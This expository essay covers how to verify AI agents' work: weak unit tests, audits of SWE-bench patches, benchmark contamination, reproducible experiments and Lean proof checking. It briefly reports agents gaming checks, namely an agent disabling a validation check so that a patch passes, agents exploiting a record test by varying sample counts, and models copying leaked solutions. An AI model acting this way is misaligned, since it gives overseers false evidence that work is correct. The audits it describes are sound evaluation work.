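Passing tests establish what a program does on the inputs in the tests. Consider a function that is meant to identify leap years:

```
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

A function meant to identify leap years returns true if the year is divisible by 4. It passes three tests, which check that it returns true for 2024, false for 2023 and true for 2000. But it also returns true for 1900, which was not a leap year because a century year must be divisible by 400.

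The function gives the wrong answer for 3 years in every 400. Testing three randomly chosen years would miss the mistake about 98 percent of the time, and a tester would need to try about 400 for a 95 percent chance of catching it. Programmers often measure coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, but here it is already 100 percent because the function has only one line.

Suppose someone adds a test for 1900. It fails, and the agent sees the input, the expected answer and the actual one. An obvious fix is to exclude every year divisible by 100. The new test then passes, but the old test for 2000 fails, so the agent adds the exception for multiples of 400. Both corrections take seconds, but they depend on someone thinking to test 1900.

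CodeStory's patch for SymPy had the same kind of gap. Wang and colleagues used a model to write tests that would distinguish the agent's patch from the human fix. One test created a point with an imaginary coordinate, again with simplification off. The human fix correctly raised an error, but CodeStory's patch accepted the point because the agent had disabled the check instead of repairing it.

Some tests are also flaky, meaning they can pass and fail on the same code because of timing, a network connection or the order in which tests run. If each test in a suite of 1,000 fails by chance once in 10,000 runs, about one in ten runs of the suite will contain a false alarm. An agent may then try to repair working code. Rerunning the failed tests usually exposes the problem but lengthens the cycle.

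Security flaws are difficult to test for because they often involve inputs that no ordinary user would enter. For example, one of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified is in Django, a framework for building websites, which accepted usernames that ended with a line break. Tests that used only ordinary usernames would have passed despite the bug.

Behavioral tests also give little information about how easy the code will be to maintain. In *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026), agents have to migrate whole projects from an outdated technology to a new one. An agent can pass the behavioral tests by copying the old implementation, so the benchmark includes a separate audit of whether the migration took place.

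The specification behind a unit test may be wrong. If a programmer believes that every fourth year is a leap year and writes a test that wrongly expects 1900 to be one, a function with the same mistake passes and a correct function fails. More tests based on the same belief can't expose the error.

### How many passing patches are wrong

Several groups have applied stricter checks to patches that passed SWE-bench's tests. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original developer changed. When Wang and colleagues ran all the developers' tests on patches from three agents, 7.8 percent of the passing patches failed. Using model-written tests, they then found that 29.6 percent of passing patches behaved differently from the human fix.

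Different behavior isn't always wrong, so the team inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 of them (28.6 percent) to be certainly incorrect. Extrapolating to the rest, they estimated that about 11 percent of all passing patches were wrong.

*UTBoost* (2025) added tests and corrected errors in how SWE-bench parsed test results. This exposed 169 wrongly accepted patches in SWE-bench Verified and changed 11 of the 45 positions on its leaderboard.

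A larger study, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), found more errors. It retested 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified. It used models to write tests for code that the old tests never ran. It also used models to create plausible but wrong patches, and added tests to catch any that still passed. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the agents' patches, or 19.8 percent, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent.

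Some of these rejections are debatable. In one task, Django had to pass a database password to another program. Yu and colleagues count 25 patches as wrong because they fail when the password is a number instead of text. The human fix handles numbers, but their summary of the request doesn't mention numeric passwords. The method includes a step that loosens overly strict tests, but it relies on models to judge which patches are equivalent, so the true rate of wrong patches may be somewhat lower.

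Maintainers judge a patch by more than whether it passes the tests. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They would have rejected about half of the passing patches. Their objections ranged from poor style to failing to fix the bug. The estimate is adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency, since they accepted only 68 percent of the original human fixes when they saw them again.

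The agents in that trial had one attempt and could not respond to comments, and the newest model dated from late 2025, so the result is weak evidence about what today's agents can do with feedback. It is stronger evidence that the tests missed much of what maintainers care about.

### Benchmark scores after the audits

Flawed tests can reject correct work as well as accept wrong work. OpenAI audited 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4 percent had serious flaws in the tests or the description. Some tests demanded a particular implementation, as in the Pylint example. Others checked for features that the description left out. In one SymPy task, the original change had fixed three bugs, but the description covered only one.

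A strong model often failed these 138 problems, so the share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark is lower than 59.4 percent. But the 82 flawed problems found among them are at least 16 percent of the benchmark's 500. Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier estimated that 5 to 10 percent were flawed.

OpenAI also found that every leading model it examined could reproduce some of the human fixes or task descriptions from memory. By then the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen to 80.9 percent, far above the scores in Jain's experiment. OpenAI concluded that further gains would mostly reflect exposure to the answers during training. In February 2026 it stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro.

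The successor benchmark did not last long either. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI then estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. If that estimate is right, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, because the sound ones are only about 70 percent of the total. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

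*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that every published leaderboard should have an audit trail that includes checks for leaked answers, a list of the hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

Newer benchmarks test their graders. For ExpertCrowd-SWE, published in November 2026, working engineers wrote 100 change requests for 87 open-source projects. The median request has 148 words, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines. Before release, each grader had to give full marks to the reference solution and none to the unchanged project. For nearly half of the tasks, the grader also had to correctly classify a set of control patches, which included valid alternatives, low-effort attempts and deliberate attempts to trick it.

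With partial credit included, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3 percent on these tasks and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.7 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model earned full credit in all five of its attempts. Pigott chose tasks that are difficult for current models, so the results don't show what share of everyday programming work agents can complete.

### A historical question that a computer could settle

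Running code can sometimes answer a question about the past. In 2000, the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves, equations now used to secure much of the web's traffic. The standard lists a 160-bit number called a seed for each of the main curves. Hashing the seed (scrambling it by a fixed public method) gives one of the curve's coefficients, so nobody could have chosen the coefficient directly.

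The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation. Suspicious cryptographers pointed out that someone could have tried many seeds and kept one whose curve had a secret weakness. The usual story was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had hashed a humorous English sentence and later forgotten it. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes a recollection that the sentence was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Solinas died in 2023, the same year that the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for finding the sentence.

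In October 2026, an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the sentence theory. It found the answer in under 30 minutes, according to Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*. Owen (2026), in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*, retraces the steps from Anthropic's account:

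1. Claude guessed that the seeds came from a random number generator in a 1990s software library, and wrote a program to look for traces of one.
2. In some seeds, the first bit of every 32-bit block was zero. The probability of this happening by chance was 1 in 5,810, but a common generator called lrand48 always produces that pattern.
3. The generator computes each internal state from the previous one by simple arithmetic, which also works in reverse. Claude reconstructed the states behind the seeds and ran the generator backwards to its starting values.
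4. For all five main NIST curves, and for five related seeds from another standard, the starting values were clock readings from between May 1997 and April 1998.

Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed the result by rewriting the procedure in another programming language. For P-256, the most widely used of the curves, the clock reading is 871696354, the number of seconds from the start of 1970 to the early hours of August 16, 1997. When the generator starts from that number, the 1,842nd candidate seed it produces is the one NIST published.

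A coincidence is practically impossible. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 2^26 seconds, so some 8,000 candidates per second make about 2^39 possible seeds. The chance of one matching a given 160-bit number by accident is about 1 in 2^121. Anyone can repeat the check on an ordinary computer, without trusting Anthropic, Claude or anyone's memory of 1997.

The discovery also makes a deliberate weakness much less plausible. Valsorda calculates that even if the NSA had been free to pick any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable candidates, it would have had about 30 bits of choice. The best-known proposal for how it might have planted a weak curve needed 70 bits.

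The record was unusually complete for a historical question, because the published seeds gave the exact output to match and the generator was still available to run. But the procedure also produces about as many suitable seeds that NIST never published, such as the 876th candidate for P-256. Valsorda and the Anthropic team tried several explanations for the omissions, including a bug in the original software, and none fitted well.

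## Replaying and resetting experiments

Valsorda could replay a calculation from 1997 because the lrand48 generator depends on a single starting number. A modern training run or agent experiment depends on much more, and anyone replaying it has to hold constant everything that can affect the result.

| What to fix | How researchers fix it | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Save the exact version, including last-minute edits | The rerun tests a different program |
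| Data | Keep an unchanged copy and record the order of use | Corrected or deleted entries shift the score |
| Software environment | Store the exact library versions in a container | An update changes a default setting or breaks the installation |
| Random seeds | Record every seed | The model starts from different parameters |
| Hardware behavior | Use the same chip, or arithmetic with a fixed order | The last digits of a sum differ |
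| The agent's actions | Log every prompt, reply, command and result | Nobody can tell which steps produced the result |

Inputs are easy to overlook. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared a language model's answers on different graphics processors. The model's prompt template silently inserted the current date, so tests that ran past midnight used two different prompts. As a result, up to 37.6 percent of answers differed between processors that would otherwise have produced matching ones. The team had to hold the date constant before it could measure any effect of the hardware.

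A log shows what an agent did, but running the agent again rarely produces the same log. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) had agents reproduce machine learning papers. They note that a rerun would not follow the original steps, because the model's replies are partly random and the agent works on a live machine. They published the files from each run so that others can at least repeat the grading. To resume an experiment partway through, an agent needs a snapshot, which is a saved copy of its files and, where necessary, of the memory of its running programs.

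### What a saved state makes possible

The simplest use of a snapshot is to undo a failed step. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs by 18 models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model efficiently. In this version, the agents had to reduce the number of training steps needed to reach a fixed loss. One model, Kimi K3, wrote a function that applied its edits to a clean copy of the training program, ran the result and restored the clean copy, so a bad edit couldn't affect the next test. Restoring files can't undo effects elsewhere, such as a sent email or a purchase.

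Snapshots also let an agent try many continuations of the same work. Suppose it has spent eight hours on a project and has 20 alternatives to test, each taking five minutes. Repeating the eight hours before every test would take about 162 hours of machine time. Starting all 20 from a snapshot adds 100 minutes to the original eight hours.

If everything else stays the same, an agent can find the cause of a result by changing one factor at a time. In an earlier experiment with about 10,000 training runs, described in Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents removed one component at a time from their best recipes. The most thorough round, which also retuned some settings, saved about 20 training steps because some components had been harmful. This method can miss components that work only in combination. In the later experiment, Claude Fable 5 tested pairs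 of changes that were harmful separately but helpful together.

Replay also lets outsiders check a result, and Prime Intellect published the code and logs from the later experiment. To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe with eight fixed seeds. A separate program accepted the claim only if the average loss was below 3.27859, slightly stricter than the official target of 3.28. Prime Intellect chose this margin so that a recipe would pass by luck only about once in a thousand attempts. It added these rules because agents in earlier runs had exploited the statistical test by varying the number of samples. An agent that submits many slightly different recipes still has more chances to pass by luck.

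### Fewer runs through shared randomness

Replay can also reduce the number of runs needed to compare two training recipes. Let *A* and *B* be their scores when both use the same seed. If each score has variance σ² and the correlation between them is ρ, the variance of the difference is

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2Cov(*A*, *B*) = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

With separate random seeds, ρ is zero and the variance is 2σ². The number of runs needed is proportional to the variance, so sharing seeds multiplies it by 1 − ρ:

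*n* = 2(1 − ρ)(*z*₁ + *z*₂)²(σ/δ)²

A correlation of 0.9 therefore cuts the number of runs to a tenth. In the example from the section on cycle time, detecting an improvement of half a standard deviation took 63 runs of each recipe. With shared seeds it takes about 7, or 9 after a correction for small samples. At five minutes per run, the comparison then takes an hour and a half instead of ten and a half hours.

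The saving depends on the correlation between the two runs' results, which researchers have to measure. A correlation of 0.5 saves only half of the runs. If one recipe uses a larger model, the same seed produces different initial parameters, and the correlation may be low. Even with identical initial parameters, small differences can grow during training until the two runs have little in common.

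The instructions in the 153-run experiment slightly overstated the noise, and in 62 of about 100 runs the agent measured it instead of relying on the stated figure. In 42 runs the agent also found that repeating a recipe on the same seed changed the loss a little, because the processors' arithmetic varied. This change was much smaller than the variation between seeds, so several models began comparing recipes on a shared seed on their own initiative. Comparing recipes on one seed can reveal a small difference with few runs, but that difference may not hold on other seeds, so the final test used eight.

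### Where replay fails on a computer

An agent that runs on a language model can be replayed exactly only if the model gives the same replies. A model normally picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random, using the probabilities it has calculated. Fixing the random seed makes those choices repeatable, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes this from making the underlying arithmetic repeatable.

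As in training runs, rounding makes a sum depend on the order in which its terms are added. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model generates, and every later token depends on that one.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 analysis by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, found that a model's replies to the same prompt vary mainly because the load on the server varies. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the processor adds numbers. The same prompt can therefore get a different reply depending on how many other requests are in the batch. The team sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times, with random sampling turned off, and received 80 different replies. According to Chugh's *Batch-Invariant Kernels*, all 1,000 matched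 for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 continued one way and 8 another. When the team replaced the arithmetic routines with versions that add in the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the fix to SGLang, a program for serving language models. In the hardest test, 50 trials produced up to 18 different outputs without the fix and only one with it. The fix made processing take 34 percent longer on average, and LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. With several other settings also held constant, two complete reinforcement learning runs of an 8-billion-parameter model followed identical curves.

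Differences between runs can return when a language model is moved to another type of processor. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) varied the type and number of processors and the batch size across 12 setups. Accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9 percent, and the length of the answers by up to 9,000 tokens. To prevent this, Cooper and colleagues made the order in which numbers are added depend only on the size of the calculation. Their method gave bit-for-bit identical results on three generations of Nvidia processors in all seven test cases, while the previous best method did so in none. Cooper's method covers the matrix multiplications that make up most of a model's work, but not its other operations.

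Outsiders can't make these repairs to a commercial web service. A provider may update a model without changing its name. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites a method that compares outputs to detect whether a provider has switched to a cheaper or less precise version. An agent can save a service's replies and play them back to repeat the original run. But if the agent takes a different step, it needs a reply that nobody recorded. Once the provider withdraws the model, no outsider can generate that reply.

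### How often researchers release enough to repeat their work

In the survey by Ding and colleagues, 20 of 24 research systems that can be run (83 percent) had released their code, but only 9 (38 percent) had released the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a particular run. The share was similar among systems for AI and machine learning research, at 8 of 19. These figures are more reliable than the survey's ratings of autonomy, since in a sample of ten systems a second coder agreed with 90 percent of the judgments about released materials. But the survey didn't test whether the released code still runs, so the share of systems whose runs others could reproduce may be lower.

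Ordinary machine learning papers also often lack code, data or a trained model. Salunkhe and colleagues used an agent to classify 687 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading conference. It classified 33 percent as having code, data and a trained model, 44 percent as having code and data but no trained model, and 13 percent as having no code.

### Agents that reproduce published results

The NanoGPT speedrun offers an unusually complete history to reproduce, because each record comes with its training program. By May 2025, 21 successive records had cut the training time from 45 minutes to under 3. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned this history into 19 tasks. In each one, an agent starts from one record's program and has 20 attempts to match the next record. Its score is the fraction of the speedup that it recovers:

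(old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

If the record fell from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent reaches 9, it scores 50 percent. Without hints, no agent averaged more than 20 percent. OpenAI's o3-mini had the best average, 46 percent, when given pseudocode, a written description and a short paper explaining each improvement.

The experiment also compared different ways of using the 20 attempts. Some agents edited the original program each time, while others branched from earlier attempts, either building on their best version or repairing a broken one. With a single type of hint, editing the original generally worked as well as branching or better. With all three types, o3-mini averaged 24 percent when editing the original and 46 percent with the best branching method. An agent that chooses a poor version to build on can lose the benefit of branching.

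A good starting point mattered more consistently. When o3-mini had to build each improvement on its own earlier code, it recovered about 60 percent of the first speedup, 20 percent of the second and none of the third. It recovered about 60 percent of the second speedup when it started from the human program instead. Resetting to a version known to work kept earlier mistakes from accumulating, although this comparison used only one model and three repetitions.

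These models date from early 2025, and newer ones are much stronger. In the 153-run experiment, Claude Fable 5 worked without hints or internet access and closed 81.7 percent of the gap between the starting program and the human record. It took almost nine days, and the score measured training steps rather than time, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

Other benchmarks cover a wider range of papers. On CORE-Bench, agents rerun code already known to work, and Salunkhe and colleagues consider the benchmark effectively solved. PaperBench is harder because agents have to write the code themselves. In early 2025, its best agent scored 27 percent on a subset where the human baseline was 41 percent, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) found no later results.

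RECLAIM, a benchmark by Salunkhe and colleagues, tests agents on 100 NeurIPS papers. For each paper, the team chose one result in advance and set aside enough computing time to reproduce it. The strongest agent overall, which ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, succeeded on 41 percent of papers with code, data and a trained model, 27 percent of those without a trained model, and 12 percent of those without code. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 did best on the papers without code, at 15 percent. The team left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, so today's best agents might do considerably better.

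Unsuccessful attempts used on average only 29 percent of their allotted computing time, so a lack of time doesn't explain the failures. The most common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was to rewrite a method without checking any part of it against the numbers in the paper, so the agent lost the speed that such checks can provide. In another 76 runs, the agent followed the method faithfully but got a result too far from the published one. Nobody had reproduced the papers by hand on the same machines, so the team can't tell whether the agent, the random seed or the hardware caused the difference.

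In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) required an agent to record evidence for each claim before it could finish. Over 12 runs on four papers, the agent matched all 158 of its targets. This was an easier test than RECLAIM because the agent divided the papers into targets itself, and the targets varied between runs. The result still suggests that agents do better when the procedure requires them to check their work.

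The largest attempt so far was a 19-day public challenge in the summer of 2026, run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Participants used coding agents to test claims from 2,226 papers accepted at ICML, another leading conference. A summary of Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, gives these results from an automated judge:

- 51 percent of the papers had at least one verified claim, and 266 papers (12 percent) were fully reproduced.
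- 23 percent had at least one claim that an agent had contradicted or disputed.
- For 242 papers, independent teams reached conflicting results.

Later review overturned some of the contradictions, so a failed reproduction is not by itself good evidence that a paper is wrong. But when teams disagree about a computation, they can exchange files and look for the step where their results diverge.

### When the starting state is gone

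Researchers who disagree about a laboratory experiment can share its protocol, but they can't replay the original experiment. An assay may consume its sample. Cells mutate as they divide, so a cell line changes with age. A patient who has taken a drug can't go back to before the first dose. Repeating the experiment therefore means using a new sample, culture or patient, which differs from the original.

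Experimenters can recover some of the benefits of replay by splitting a blood sample between two tests or comparing animals from the same litter, which raises ρ in the formula above. Freezing many vials of the same cells comes close to saving a snapshot, but thawing affects the cells and each vial can be used only once. Recorded observations, such as past weather, can be replayed indefinitely, but they don't show what would have happened under different conditions.

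The replication benchmark *ReplicatorBench* (2026) covers 39 cases from the social and behavioral sciences in which the agent doesn't receive the new data it needs. Rerunning the original analysis would show whether the calculations were correct, but someone has to collect data from other people to learn whether the finding holds for them.

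## Formal proof checkers

Repeating an experiment takes new samples or patients, but rechecking a formal proof takes only the proof and a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle. Taylor (2026) notes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that Lean is the most popular among mathematicians. Taylor, a mathematician who checks his own papers with Lean, chose it mainly for Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics that Lean has already checked.

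### How Lean checks a proof

In many programming languages every value has a type, such as whole number or text, and a type checker rejects a program that tries to divide a word by two. Lean applies the same mechanism to logic. A mathematical statement is a type, and a proof of it is an expression, called a term, of that type. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. For example, a proof that every multiple of 4 is even can be a function that takes a number *m* with *n* = 4*m* and returns 2*m* and evidence that *n* = 2(2*m*). Lean checks a proof by working out the term's type and comparing it with the statement.

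The terms for serious theorems are far too long to write by hand, so people and agents write tactics, which are short commands that build the term. Here is an attempt to prove that 0 + *n* = *n* for every natural number *n*:

```
theorem zero_plus (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
  rfl
```

The first line names and states the theorem, and the second is the attempted proof. The tactic `rfl` succeeds if both sides become identical after Lean applies the definitions. Here it fails, and Lean reports that the left-hand side, `0 + n`, is not equal by definition to the right-hand side, `n`. Lean defines addition by working through the second number: *n* + 0 is *n*, and *n* + (*k* + 1) is (*n* + *k*) + 1. The same proof would therefore work for *n* + 0 = *n*, but in 0 + *n* the second number is unknown, so neither rule applies.

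A proof by induction repairs this. It covers zero first and then goes from each number to the next:

```
theorem zero_plus (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih => rw [Nat.add_succ, ih]
```

In the `zero` case the second number is known, so `rfl` works. In the `succ` case, `ih` is the assumption that 0 + *k* = *k*. The tactic `rw` rewrites 0 + (*k* + 1) as (0 + *k*) + 1 and then replaces 0 + *k* with *k*, so the two sides match.

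Tactics are complicated programs and can contain mistakes. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that every proof therefore has to pass Lean's kernel, a small program that checks the finished term. A faulty tactic can waste an agent's time, but Lean accepts a false theorem only if the kernel is faulty too.

### The loop built on the checker

An agent can make a repair like this one without help. It writes a tactic or a whole proof, Lean returns an error or a list of remaining goals, and the agent tries again. For a short lemma (an intermediate theorem), this usually takes seconds. These results can also serve as training rewards. Ding and colleagues list several families of provers that learn or search this way, including DeepSeek-Prover, Kimina-Prover and Goedel-Prover.

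The best-known case is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that competed unofficially at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. *Nature* published DeepMind's paper on it in November 2025, according to the timeline on Lean's website. AlphaProof's loop had four stages:

1. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, with many versions of each, which gave about 80 million formal statements.
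2. A neural network proposed tactics, and a search related to the one DeepMind had used for chess and Go explored sequences of them. After each tactic, Lean returned the remaining goals.
3. When the search proved or disproved a statement, the network trained on that proof, so later searches started from better guesses.
4. For the hardest problems, the system generated a large number of variants and trained on those too before returning to the original.

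Some of the translations didn't match the original problems, but this did little harm in training because the system could still practise on them and Lean could still check its proofs correctly. In the competition, a mistranslation would have meant solving the wrong problem, so people translated the questions by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the five questions that were not about geometry. Together with a separate geometry system, it scored 28 of 42 points, which is silver-medal level. It needed up to three days for a problem, while contestants have nine hours for all six.

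A checker also lets many agents work on one proof. Once they agree on the statement of a lemma, one agent can prove it while others use it, and none of them has to trust another's reasoning. This matters more as proofs get longer. The 2026 formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem contains 29,500 intermediate theorems. A reviewer who judged each one with 99.9 percent reliability, making independent mistakes, would have less than a one in a trillion chance of judging them all correctly.

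### Three large proofs in eleven weeks

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long and took months to verify. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, September 4, 2026) describes how Claude wrote a complete proof in 13 million lines of Lean over 11 days. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher, started the project, and Claude then worked largely on its own.

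Two months later, a team of 1,000 agents did it again with a newer model and more general tools (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). This took 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That was almost nine times as fast as the first attempt, but the first attempt used only dozens of agents, so the speedup can't all be attributed to the better model.

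Anthropic's agents formalized mathematics that people had already worked out. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a five-year project to formalize a more modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, compiled the code and confirmed that it checks out. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, he writes that the agents followed a 1995 exposition by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor. He was already 99.9 percent sure that the theorem was proved, so for him the result mainly shows how quickly AI can now formalize research.

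The second project, a formalization of the classification of finite simple groups, did change the mathematics. Groups are algebraic structures that describe symmetry, and the classification lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof covers about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues credit 31 people by name in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, and include the initial blueprint they gave the agents.

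Most of the errors found were typos or forgotten conditions, but Axiom counts 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese report on the project, says that a step in a 1986 proof fails for one particular group, PSL₂(49). Axiom worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two of the theorem's veterans, to fill the gap with a new theorem. The agents could not get the faulty step through Lean, so finding the error did not depend on a reader noticing it.

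An earlier team of 15 people took six years to formalize the Feit–Thompson theorem, one part of the classification of finite simple groups. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that FormaTheoria, a Tsinghua University system that hands doubtful cases to people, formalized this theorem and three others in about seven months. Running independent tasks in parallel made the work 4.2 times as fast. The article, from early September, still described a full formalization of the classification as a long way off, but Axiom released one within eight weeks.

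The third proof, of the Riemann hypothesis, was new. This conjecture from 1859 concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, which control how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof, written with Claude, on November 20 as a Lean library of 17 million lines. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

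The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was 17 million lines long, and reading it at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take almost 600 days. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists each check with its running time. One independent checker, nanoda, took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another, con-leche, took a little over three minutes on 64. Anyone with a large enough computer can download the proof and repeat these checks. A version of only 76,000 lines followed on November 25, and Michael Rubinstein's checks, reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), confirmed it too.

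### A true theorem about the wrong thing

The official manual, The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the intended statement. A small mistake in a definition can make a famous problem trivial. A number is perfect if it equals the sum of its divisors other than itself, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. Mathematicians have wondered for centuries whether any odd number is perfect. Suppose an agent forgets the words "other than itself":

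```
def PerfectNumber (n : ℕ) : Prop :=
  (∑ d ∈ n.divisors, d) = n

theorem odd_perfect : ∃ n, Odd n ∧ PerfectNumber n :=
  ⟨1, odd_one, by simp [PerfectNumber]⟩
```

The only divisor of 1 is 1, so this definition makes 1 an odd perfect number. The kernel accepts the proof because every step is correct. With `properDivisors` in place of `divisors`, the sum for 1 would be 0 and the proof would fail. The theorem's name and its last two lines look right, so a reader has to check the definition to find the mistake.

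Other mistakes make a statement false, and these are less dangerous because no proof will pass. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that does not exclude zero. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. An agent could waste days on it, but could not produce a proof that Lean would accept.

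How much a person has to read varies widely. The Riemann hypothesis takes one line in Mathlib, given the library's definition of zeta. In words, if zeta is 0 at a complex number *s*, then the real part of *s* is ½, unless *s* is one of the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, or the point 1, where zeta is undefined in ordinary mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reported a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before the proof, so Alpöge could not have altered the statement to fit the proof.

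At the other extreme, the statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them in a library that AI wrote. In November Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups, called sporadic groups. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem. This is a reasonable argument against one kind of error. If the definition of a sporadic group described some other group, the real one would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. The argument doesn't help if a definition is loose enough to include groups that don't belong, because that makes the theorem easier to prove.

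Few studies have measured how often formal statements fail to match the claims they are meant to express. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with code and finds that in about 38 cases, or 13 percent, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, in full generality, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and the 13 percent includes unfinished code.

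*The Footprint Moved*, from the website Artificial Wasteland, describes an audit of the site's own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all of them, but 13 statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved. Both counts concern the gap between a text and its code, and neither measures how often an AI translation changes a theorem's meaning without being noticed. Measuring that would require experts to compare a random sample line by line.

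### Auditing a machine-written proof

The manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead the reader. It treats unreviewed AI-written proofs as malicious, whatever the person who ran the agent intended. The checks on the Riemann proof followed four questions that Buzzard had published nine days earlier: whether the statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid.

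Compiling can be the slowest part. The Fermat proof takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as the whole of Mathlib, even with 96 processor cores, and Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory. Buzzard put the code in a sandbox, because a Lean file is a program and could in theory delete the user's files.

To check that a library proves the intended statement, auditors write a separate file with only the statement and a placeholder for the proof. A program called comparator then tests whether the library's theorem has the same statement. For the Riemann hypothesis, two independent tools found an exact match with Mathlib's version.

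The next thing to inspect is what the proof assumes. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. In the slides for *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, van Doorn (2019) stated the classification of finite simple groups in Lean with the help of this one:

```
axiom omitted {P : Prop} : P
```

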